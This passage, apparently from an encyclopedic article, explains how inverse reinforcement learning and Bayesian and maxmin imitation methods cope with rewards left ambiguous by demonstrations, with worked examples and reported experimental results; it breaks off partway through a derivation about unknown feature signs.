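# Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning: acting well when demonstrations leave the reward uncertain

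## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and why many rewards fit

Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL) is a method for deciding how a machine should act when the examples it learned a task from fit more than one possible goal. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced the method. In imitation learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program that drives a car, learns how to behave from demonstrations. Some methods copy the demonstrator's actions. Others infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, to explain why the demonstrator acted that way, and then use it to plan. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a given reward to behaviour.

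People use demonstrations because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers but did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors. Showing someone how to drive is easier, but a demonstration almost never singles out one reward, and the best action can depend on which reward is the true one.

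### The decision problem in symbols

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ below 1. For example, a robot is on a carpet tile, with a stone tile ahead and a charger beyond that. The task ends at the charger. The tiles and the charger are the states, "forward" and "wait" are the actions, and every action on a tile has a reward of −1.

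A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state; "always go forward" is a policy. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 the reward of −1 for the robot's second step counts as −0.9. The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards, here −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A Q-value is the return from taking an action now and following some policy afterwards, and the optimal Q-value is the Q-value when that policy is the best possible one. On the carpet, going forward has an optimal Q-value of −1.9, and waiting a turn has one of −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71.

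The occupancy measure u has one entry for each state and action: the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes that action in that state. For the robot that always goes forward, the entry is 1 for the carpet, 0.9 for the stone and 0 for every kind of waiting. With the rewards listed in the same order as a vector r, the return is a simple product:

return = uᵀr = 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

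This form separates what the policy does (u) from how good that is (r). Someone who knows the environment can compute u exactly without knowing anything about r.

Large problems need a more compact way to represent the reward. Brown and colleagues, like most of the field, write r = Φw, where each row of the matrix Φ lists the features of one state and action, and w holds one weight per feature. The policy's feature counts are then μ = Φᵀu, and its return is μᵀw. If the features are "carpet" and "stone", the robot's counts are (1, 0.9). If the weight on stone turns out to be −5 instead of −1, the return falls to −1 − 4.5 = −5.5, even though the robot behaves the same way.

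### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that maps the demonstrated states to the demonstrated actions. It needs no reward and no model of the environment. Its known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next action is less reliable, which can take it further away still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that with discrete states and actions, the gap between error in training and error in use grows at most with the square of the task's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the gap can grow exponentially, even when the physical system is stable. It also finds that demonstrations with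 good coverage avoid the problem, so cloning remains a reasonable choice where the agent will meet the same situations as the demonstrator. For other cases, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists remedies that include IRL with a known model of the environment.

Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions carried a positive reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. One learner copied the demonstrator's action wherever it had a record of one and moved at random elsewhere. The other inferred a reward with one weight per region and used it to plan. The reward-based learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a handful of demonstrated paths, while the copying learner needed far more. This was largely because the copying learner had to learn what to do in each of 16,384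 cells, while the reward-based learner had to learn only 64 weights. The reward-based learner also benefited from using the same 64 features that the researchers had used to build the true reward.

A learned reward can be useful in places where nobody has given demonstrations. A reward weight for carpet applies to carpet anywhere, including rooms the demonstrator never entered, and a planner can combine it with a map to choose sensible actions there. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the example of a robot whose demonstrations come from a simulator. The real world has different dynamics and perhaps extra constraints, so a copied policy can fail where a new plan made from the right reward would not. A weight for carpet doesn't help a planner decide whether to cross gravel, so the demonstrations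 must carry information about every feature that matters in the new place.

### What standard IRL returns

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a growing list of policies. At each round it looks for the weights w under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a small number ε. A random mixture of the listed policies then has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's counts μ_E, and for any weight vector of length at most 1,

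|wᵀμ(π) − wᵀμ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

If two policies have similar feature counts, their returns are similar under every linear reward with bounded weights. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts therefore does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's reward, without knowing what that reward is. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Later work interprets the same procedure as a defence against the worst possible reward.

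The guarantee covers the policy but not the weights, and Abbeel and Ng said plainly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Their driving simulator shows how far off the weights can be. In one of five styles, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane for two minutes and ignored all other cars, hitting some of them. The learned controller did the same, but its weights gave collisions a slightly positive value (0.009). They also rated the left lane (−0.28) and the right lane (−0.51) far below driving off the road on either side (about −0.01), although the demonstrator had visited neither the outer lanes nor the roadside. The weights did no harm while the car stayed in the middle lane, but if that lane were closed, a planner using them could well drive off the road.

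Feature matching has an ambiguity of its own, because many different policies can share the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed it with a principle from statistics: of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated counts, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preferences. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

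P(path) ∝ exp(wᵀf),

where f holds the path's feature counts. Paths of equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. To fit w, the algorithm compares the demonstrated counts with the counts that the current weights predict, raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators show more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the two agree. At that point the counts match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

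Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned one set of weights for road types, speeds, lanes and turns from trips to many destinations, then predicted 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real one, against 72% for a model that always picked the fastest route. The weights therefore carried over to new trips on the same roads, but this doesn't show that they were the drivers' real preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai warn in their review of such models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), that a reward which reproduces current routes may not credibly forecast what drivers would do after a toll or a road closure.

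Both methods are standard IRL in the sense that they return one policy or one reward, with no measure of how many others would have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some changes to a reward don't alter behaviour. Doubling every cost in the corridor, for example, leaves the best route the same. Adding a constant to every reward also has no effect on behaviour, provided the robot keeps receiving the constant forever, including at the charger. If the task ends at the charger, adding a constant can change the best behaviour. For example, if we add 2 to each step, so that a step on a tile pays +1, the robot does best to wait on the carpet indefinitely, for a return of 10 instead of 1.9.

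Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for an end state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted total along any path, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. If Φ is 10 on the stone tile and 0 elsewhere, the step onto the stone earns 8 instead of −1, and the step off it earns −11 instead of −1. The discounted total for the two steps is still 8 − 0.9 × 11 = −1.9.

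More demonstrations of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that even infinitely many demonstrations leave potential shaping undetermined. This holds both for a perfect demonstrator and for one who makes random mistakes but favours better actions (the Boltzmann-rational model of Bayesian IRL). The reward's scale is a partial exception, because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when a worse action loses more reward. A learner that already knows how error-prone the demonstrator is can therefore infer the scale from the mistakes.

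Demonstrations constrain the rewards of states the demonstrator never visited only loosely, if at all. Suppose the corridor has a side door and the demonstrator always walks past it. If she chooses well, the room behind it is not worth the detour. This gives the room's value an upper bound but no lower bound, since the room may be merely dull or it may wreck the robot. If the room had no door, her walks would give neither bound. Another thousand walks from the same start by the same faultless demonstrator would add no information. It would help to have walks that begin inside the room, or a clumsier demonstrator who eventually strays through the side door. Skalse and colleagues show that with enough data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the only states whose rewards remain entirely unconstrained are those that nobody can reach.

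Some of the ambiguity also comes from having too few demonstrations. If one demonstrated walk goes left at a fork, left may be better, or the two ways may be equal and the demonstrator had to pick one. Fifty more walks would settle the question. More demonstrations of the same kind reliably remove only this part of the ambiguity.

### The feasible set

Instead of picking one reward, a learner can keep the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations under a stated assumption about the demonstrator. For a demonstrator assumed to act optimally, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define this set as every reward under which her return equals the best return any policy could achieve. In the notation above, that is every r with u_Eᵀr ≥ uᵀr for all attainable occupancies u, where u_E is the demonstrator's occupancy. A weaker assumption,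 such as that she acts within some margin of optimal, gives a larger set.

The idea goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which first characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) spells out the members of the set for tasks of fixed length. With discounting, and with the demonstrator's action known in every state, the recipe is

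r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a),

where the sum runs over next states s′, V is any function of the state, and A is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the others. The V terms are potential shaping again. The A term is a penalty of unknown size on everything she did not do. Setting both to zero gives a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration whatever.

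Because P and γ appear in the formula, shaping that cancels in one environment need not cancel in another. Two rewards that imply the same behaviour in the demonstrator's environment may therefore imply different behaviour elsewhere. For the same reason, behaviour in other environments can help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, when the degree of randomness in the demonstrator's choices is known, seeing the same reward pursued under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify it up to a constant. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, intersect the feasible reward sets of several imperfect demonstrators. They prove that the intersection shrinks when an added demonstrator is close enough to optimal and reaches new states and actions often enough. A constant reward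 still remains in every such intersection.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes keeping the whole set of rewards as a way to postpone choosing one. A decision is still needed, because a robot has to do something. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were the true one.

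### Ground of unknown value

Brown and colleagues built a small example in which that habit becomes risky. The world is a grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. Each colour has its own penalty per step, and the agent knows neither. A demonstrator walks to the exit over white cells only. The agent starts in the top right, where it has no demonstrated action to copy, and the short route to the exit crosses red cells.

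The demonstration suggests that leaving the grid is good and that white is better than red, but it doesn't show by how much. If red is only a little worse than white, the agent should cross it, because the detour passes through many more white cells, each with a negative reward. If red is far worse, the agent should go around. Both rewards are in the feasible set, and more demonstrations over the same white cells would not rule out either. Feature matching also offers limited guidance, because its guarantee compares policies with nearly equal feature counts, and an agent that starts somewhere else may be unable to match the demonstrator's counts.

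## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gives each reward a probability. In the grid of white and red cells, it can therefore represent whether red is more likely to be harmless or ruinous, which the feasible set can't. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before any demonstration, and updates it with each action the demonstrator takes to get the posterior.

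### From a prior to a posterior

For the update, the learner needs to know how probable each action would be if a given reward were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her return and not exploring, and that her way of choosing doesn't change over time. Given the reward, each choice then depends only on the state she is in. They model her as Boltzmann-rational: she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its optimal Q-value), and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrated pairs of state and action, D, gives the likelihood:

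P(D|r) = ∏ exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,b))

Here Q\* is the optimal Q-value under reward r, and the sum runs over all the actions b that she could have taken in state s. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

P(r|D) = P(D|r) × P(r) / P(D)

P(D) is the same for every reward and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The environment's transition probabilities are also the same for every reward, so they cancel.

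The 2007 paper treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it changes with the reward. Without the denominator, adding the same positive amount to every reward in an endless task would raise every Q-value and make the reward function look more probable, although it predicts the same behaviour. Later papers use the full form above.

Suppose a demonstrator can go left or right at a fork. The Q-value of going left is 0.1 higher than that of going right under reward A, and 0.1 lower under reward B. With β = 10, she goes left with probability 0.73 if A is true and 0.27 if B is true. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.7, so each time she goes left, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by e. After three such choices, even odds become about 20 to 1, which gives A a probability of 95%. If she then goes right once, the odds fall to about 7 to 1.

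With β = 1, the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, and each choice multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Three choices raise the probability of A to 57%. The same behaviour can be strong or weak evidence depending on β. The learner usually has to assume a value for β, and a value that is too high makes it overconfident.

### Rewards on ground nobody visited

Under this likelihood, demonstrations that avoid an option give little evidence of how bad it is. In the corridor with a side door, let x be the Q-value of entering the room minus the Q-value of walking on. With β = 10, the demonstrator walks past with probability 1/(1 + exp(10x)). If the room were attractive, with x = 1, this would happen about once in 22,000 times, so a single walk past nearly rules that reward out. If the room is merely dull, with x = −1, she walks past with probability 0.99995, and if it would wreck the robot, with x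 = −5, the probability is even closer to 1. Even a thousand walks past the door change the odds between "dull" and "ruinous" by less than 5%.

The posterior therefore keeps roughly the shape of the prior over rewards too low to make the room worth visiting. If the room has no door, every possible reward for it gives the same likelihood, so the posterior for that reward equals the prior, provided the prior treats the room's reward as independent of the others.

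This makes the prior important exactly where the agent has no demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between two limits when nothing is known about the task. For tasks in which most states hardly matter, they suggest a distribution that peaks at zero, and for tasks with a few goal states, one with peaks at both ends of the range. They also describe a prior for adventure games that links the rewards of similar situations. With such links, or with reward features that many states share, evidence about the reward in one state is also evidence about the rewards in others.

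Lazzati and Metelli proved that a uniform prior over rewards can make some policies more probable than others before any demonstration. For example, suppose that going left leads to one room and going right leads to a choice between two rooms, all equally far away. If the three rooms have independent rewards from the same uniform distribution, the best room is on the right two times out of three, so the learner initially assigns a higher probability to the demonstrator going right. Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that removes this bias by limiting the size of the Q-values instead of the rewards. The correction depends on the environment and may not hold in a different one.

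### Acting on the mean reward

The agent still has to choose one policy. The obvious choice is the policy with the highest average return over the posterior, and finding it turns out to need only one reward. The return of a policy is uᵀr, and the occupancy measure u doesn't depend on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

E[uᵀr] = uᵀE[r],

and the policy that maximises the left side is the optimal policy for the mean reward E[r]. Ramachandran and Amir proved this result and pointed out that the same policy also minimises the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true reward. That loss is E[best possible return under r] − uᵀE[r], and the policy has no influence on the first term. The argument assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.

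The result makes planning easy, but it also means that ordinary Bayesian IRL estimates how uncertain the reward is and then ignores that uncertainty when choosing actions. Suppose an agent can take a short route over two red cells or a detour over six white ones, with no discounting. Each white cell has a penalty of 1. Under the posterior, the penalty per red cell is 1 with probability 90% and 15 with probability 10%, so its mean is 2.4. The expected penalty is 4.8 for the short route and 6 for the detour, so the agent takes the short route. It would make the same choice if it knew that the penalty per red cell was exactly 2.4, even though the posterior gives a 10% chance that the short route's total penalty is 30.

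The mean does reflect how bad the unlikely case is. If red cost 30 with probability 10%, its mean cost would be 3.9, the crossing would cost 7.8 on average, and the agent would take the detour. But the agent ignores the spread of possible returns around their average.

Another common choice is the most probable reward, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. In the example, this is the reward under which a red cell carries a penalty of 1, so the agent crosses the red cells however bad the other case is. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the mean represents the posterior better, because posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks. They also proved that Ng and Russell's early IRL algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, when the demonstrator is optimal and her whole policy is known. Brown and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL often optimises for only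 the mean or the MAP reward, a gap that BROIL aims to fill.

Lazzati and Metelli derived the mean reward under their own prior. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose action probabilities are known in every state, the mean reward of an action is, up to rescaling, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of her most frequent action in that state. At the fork, where she goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, left gets a reward of 0 and right gets −1. Planning with this reward mostly means repeating what the demonstrator did wherever possible. In a simulated grid where the effects of the arrow actions were reversed, the resulting policy resembled the one whose occupancy measure was closest to the demonstrator's.

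### Sampling, and why it is slow

Computing the mean exactly would require adding up over every possible reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders through the space of rewards and spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. It only has to compare the probabilities of two rewards at a time, so it never needs P(D). Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

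1. Pick a random reward from a grid of possible rewards and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the new reward. If another action now has a higher Q-value in some state, compute the new optimal policy, starting from the old one.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the new reward by that of the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new reward. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio. A reward that is 20 times less probable, for example, has a 1 in 20 chance of being accepted.
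5. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The average of the recorded rewards estimates the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. Its reward estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less return.

Steps 3 and 4 take the most computation, because the likelihood of a reward depends on its optimal Q-values, and finding those requires solving a whole decision problem. PolicyWalk saves work by starting from the previous policy, which is usually nearly right. But neighbouring samples are so similar that it takes many of them to provide as much information as one independent sample. In a later test on small grids, PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds per effectively independent sample with 9 states, and 246 seconds with 144 states.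 For an Atari video game, solving the decision problem means training a neural network to play, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that a single sample would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk needs about N² steps for N states, but the proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. With β fixed, such small rewards make the differences between Q-values small, so the theorem covers only cases where the demonstrations change the odds between rewards by a limited factor.

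When demonstrations come from several people, the learner also has to decide who was pursuing which reward. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, used a prior that doesn't fix the number of rewards. On a grid of 100 cells with coloured objects, their sampler perfectly sorted 20 demonstrations from two types of demonstrator. With three types, it found the right number of rewards but scored 0.48 to 0.58 for the sorting, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because some types took similar paths. Running the sampler on eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast but reduced the sorting score from 0.80 to 0.14 in the two-type task. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the drop to how they merged the results. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses demonstrations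 from groups of interacting agents. Its main method first infers a posterior over policies, then derives the rewards from it.

### Approximating the posterior with AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sampling altogether. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. A second network outputs Q-values, from which the agent takes its policy. Training adjusts both networks together to do three things:

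- make the demonstrated actions probable under the Q-values;
- keep the reward distribution close to the prior;
- keep the two networks consistent, so that the reward implied by the Q-values is probable under the reward distribution.

AVRIL therefore never solves a separate decision problem for each reward. It also needs no model of the environment and no interaction with it, which matters in medicine, where an algorithm cannot try treatments on patients. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on intensive-care records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator or give antibiotics. It predicted held-out decisions more accurately than the other methods they tried. The reward it learned for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average.

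Predicting actions well doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is right, though. In a small grid, AVRIL was most uncertain where the demonstrator had not been, as it should be, but its design makes it too confident overall. It learns a single set of Q-values, which implies a single reward. The reward distribution has to stay close to that reward, so it becomes too narrow.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) tested AVRIL on a grid of nine cells with a goal worth 10 and a hazard worth −30. Under AVRIL's posterior, the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard were extremely improbable. AVRIL also rated the hazard no worse than most other cells, because the demonstrator never entered it and AVRIL had no model of the environment from which to infer that she could have entered it. A version of AVRIL with such a model fixed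 this second problem.

### Starting from Q-values

The same paper introduced ValueWalk, a sampling method that reverses the order of the calculation. Going from a reward to its optimal Q-values requires planning, but going back takes a single step with the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,a′)

The sum is over the next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For the robot on the carpet, going forward has a Q-value of −1.9, and the best Q-value on the stone tile is −1. The reward for going forward is therefore −1.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = −1, which is correct. ValueWalk proposes a set of Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and computes the matching rewards to look up their prior probability. A correction factor accounts for the change from rewards to Q-values. Because the whole calculation is smooth, ValueWalk can also use the slope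 to make long jumps that still land on probable values.

On the nine-cell grid, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, compared with 246 for PolicyWalk. Its posterior also captured how rewards depend on each other. For example, the goal's reward could be slightly negative, but only if the other cells' rewards were negative too, because the demonstrator might then have gone to the goal just to end the task.

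On three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to come close to the demonstrator's performance. But it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

QVIRL, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues introduced in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fits a simple distribution instead of sampling, as AVRIL does, and starts from Q-values and computes the rewards from the Bellman equation, as ValueWalk does. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and how strongly the Q-values vary together. These correlations matter because the likelihood depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so the demonstrations may show clearly that left is 0.1 better than right while leaving the level of both unknown. The Bellman equation also takes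 a maximum over Q-values, and the maximum of several normally distributed quantities isn't normally distributed, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of about the same mean and variance.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the quality of the posterior on 100 random grids of 64 cells. In each grid, the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. They counted how often the true reward of a cell lay inside a method's 90% interval, which should happen 90% of the time. They also planned with each method's mean reward and measured the return under the true reward.

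| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | True return (0 = random, 100 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 0.49 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 1.70 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though the researchers had tuned it on separate grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. Its policy did worse than moving at random. QVIRL came close to ValueWalk in both interval coverage and policy performance.

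Accurate intervals alone are weak evidence that QVIRL learned the right things from the demonstrations. If the prior matches the way the researchers generated the rewards, the 90% intervals of a learner that ignored the demonstrations would also contain the true reward 90% of the time. The distance from ValueWalk's posterior and the true return are better evidence. The test also used a demonstrator who behaved exactly as the likelihood assumes, so it measures how good the approximation is but doesn't show how well the method would work with demonstrations from a real person.

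QVIRL can also learn from the raw screen images of video games. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't produce a posterior, did about as well, scoring 20.0 and 740. Nobody has a reference posterior for these games, so the evidence that QVIRL's intervals are accurate comes only from the small grids.

In large tasks, the balance between the demonstrations and the prior also depends on a setting the user must choose, which affects the width of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues recommend training on extra data outside the demonstrations, because otherwise the posterior is not trained where uncertainty matters most. They also use the posterior to find risk-averse policies and to choose which demonstrations to request next.

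### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown, Coleman and colleagues, avoids planning by using a different kind of evidence. Someone ranks the demonstrations, or at least compares some pairs of them, and the likelihood is the probability of those comparisons. If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the probability of this under a reward r is

exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))),

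where R is the total reward along the demonstration. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. The arithmetic is the same as at the fork, with the total rewards of two demonstrations in place of two Q-values. If one hypothesis puts j ahead by 0.1 and another puts it behind by 0.1, then with β = 10 each such comparison multiplies the odds by e. Adding up the rewards along a recorded path requires no planning and no access to the environment.

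To handle video games, Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to summarise each screen in 64 features. It then freezes the network and samples only the weights on those features. Each demonstration's feature totals stay fixed, so testing a new reward takes just a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations and the 66 comparisons between them, the method drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. The posterior covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the features, so more sampling cannot reveal whether the network has missed something that matters to the demonstrator.

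Brown and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games, once with the mean reward and once with the MAP reward. The agents had no access to the game score, although the researchers had used it to rank the demonstrations. The table shows average scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
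| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both rewards led to better play than the best demonstration in every game, since a ranking shows what counts as improvement. The mean reward was far better in Enduro and somewhat better in Seaquest and Space Invaders, while the differences in the other two games were small compared with the variation between plays. T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward to the same rankings, did better than the mean reward in Enduro and Seaquest and worse in the other three games. Having a posterior therefore did not reliably raise the average score, which one might expect when the agent uses only the posterior mean.

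The better kind of evidence depends on the demonstrators. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian IRL on small grids where both were feasible. Standard Bayesian IRL was clearly better when it had more than five optimal demonstrations and no human ranked them. When the demonstrations were ranked and of mixed quality, Bayesian REX always did better, even against a version of Bayesian IRL that used the researchers' labels of which demonstrations were good and which were bad.

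## Imitation that prepares for the worst possible reward

A Bayesian learner needs a prior, and its conclusions about states the demonstrator never visited come almost entirely from that prior. Maxmin imitation starts from a set of rewards that might be true, without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Its choice depends heavily on which rewards are in the set.

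### Imitation as a game

Maxmin imitation works like a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the reward that gives the agent the lowest score, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under that reward. The adversary is there only to provide a guarantee. If the true reward is one the adversary could have picked, the agent's score under the true reward can't be lower than its worst score in the game.

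Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, let the adversary choose one weight per feature. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. Someone therefore has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and define it so that more is better (for example, "no collision" instead of "collision"). The agent looks for the policy that achieves

v = max over π of min over w of wᵀ(μ(π) − μ_E),

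where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator. The number v, called the value of the game, is the gain over the demonstrator that the agent can guarantee.

Suppose the demonstrator's feature counts are (3, 2) and another policy's are (4, 2.5). That policy's score is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0.5. The adversary minimises this score by putting all the weight on the second feature, so the policy beats the demonstrator by at least 0.5 under every reward in the set.

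The value of the game is never below zero. If the adversary had to move first, the agent would know the reward and could choose the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not affect the value, as long as the agent can randomise among policies.

There are far too many policies to compare one by one, so Syed and Schapire find an approximate solution in rounds:

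1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the optimal policy for the current weights, and its feature counts.
3. Shift weight towards the features on which this policy compares worst with the demonstrator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return a random mixture of all the policies found.

The number of rounds their proof requires grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so it only doubles when the number of features rises from 10 to 100. The corresponding bound for Abbeel and Ng's method grows 20-fold.

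Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, not touching another car, and staying on the road. Crashes and departures from the road are counted per second.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Abbeel and Ng's method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast, indifferent to collisions | fast, 1.1 crashes, 0 departures | fast, 1.1 crashes, 0 departures | fast, 0.5 crashes, 0 departures |
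| Drives slowly, tries to crash and leave the road | slow, 2.23 crashes, 8 departures | slow, 2.23 crashes, 8 departures | medium, 0 crashes, 0 departures |
| None | – | – | medium, 0 crashes, 0 departures |

The fast driver already went at top speed, so no policy could guarantee a gain over this driver. Slowing down to avoid more crashes would have meant a loss if only speed mattered. In the test without a demonstrator, the agent maximised its worst-case return instead of its worst-case gain.

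The improvement over the slow driver depends on the researchers' view of good driving. If that driver valued crashes, the learner did worse by the driver's own reward, but the fixed signs ruled out a positive reward for crashes.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single calculation, known as LPAL. A linear programme maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Here the unknowns are the policy's occupancy measure u and a number B:

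- maximise B;
- make each feature count in Φᵀu exceed the demonstrator's by at least B;
- keep u non-negative and consistent with the environment, so that the occupancy of each state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted occupancy that flows in from other states.

The largest possible B is the value of the game. Dividing each entry of u by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action in that state. Syed and colleagues report that this method was up to 100 times faster than existing methods in their experiments. It also produces one ordinary policy, whereas earlier methods returned a mixture of policies, from which the agent draws one at the start and follows it throughout.

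### Why unknown signs lead back to copying

Now suppose nobody knows which features are good. The adversary may choose positive or negative weights, as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1. Let d = μ(π) − μ_E be the difference in feature counts. The score wᵀd can't fall below −max|dᵢ|, because the weights have a total size of at most 1. The adversary can reach this limit by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, with a negative sign if the agent has more of it and a positive sign if it has less. Therefore

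min over w of wᵀd = −max|dᵢ|.

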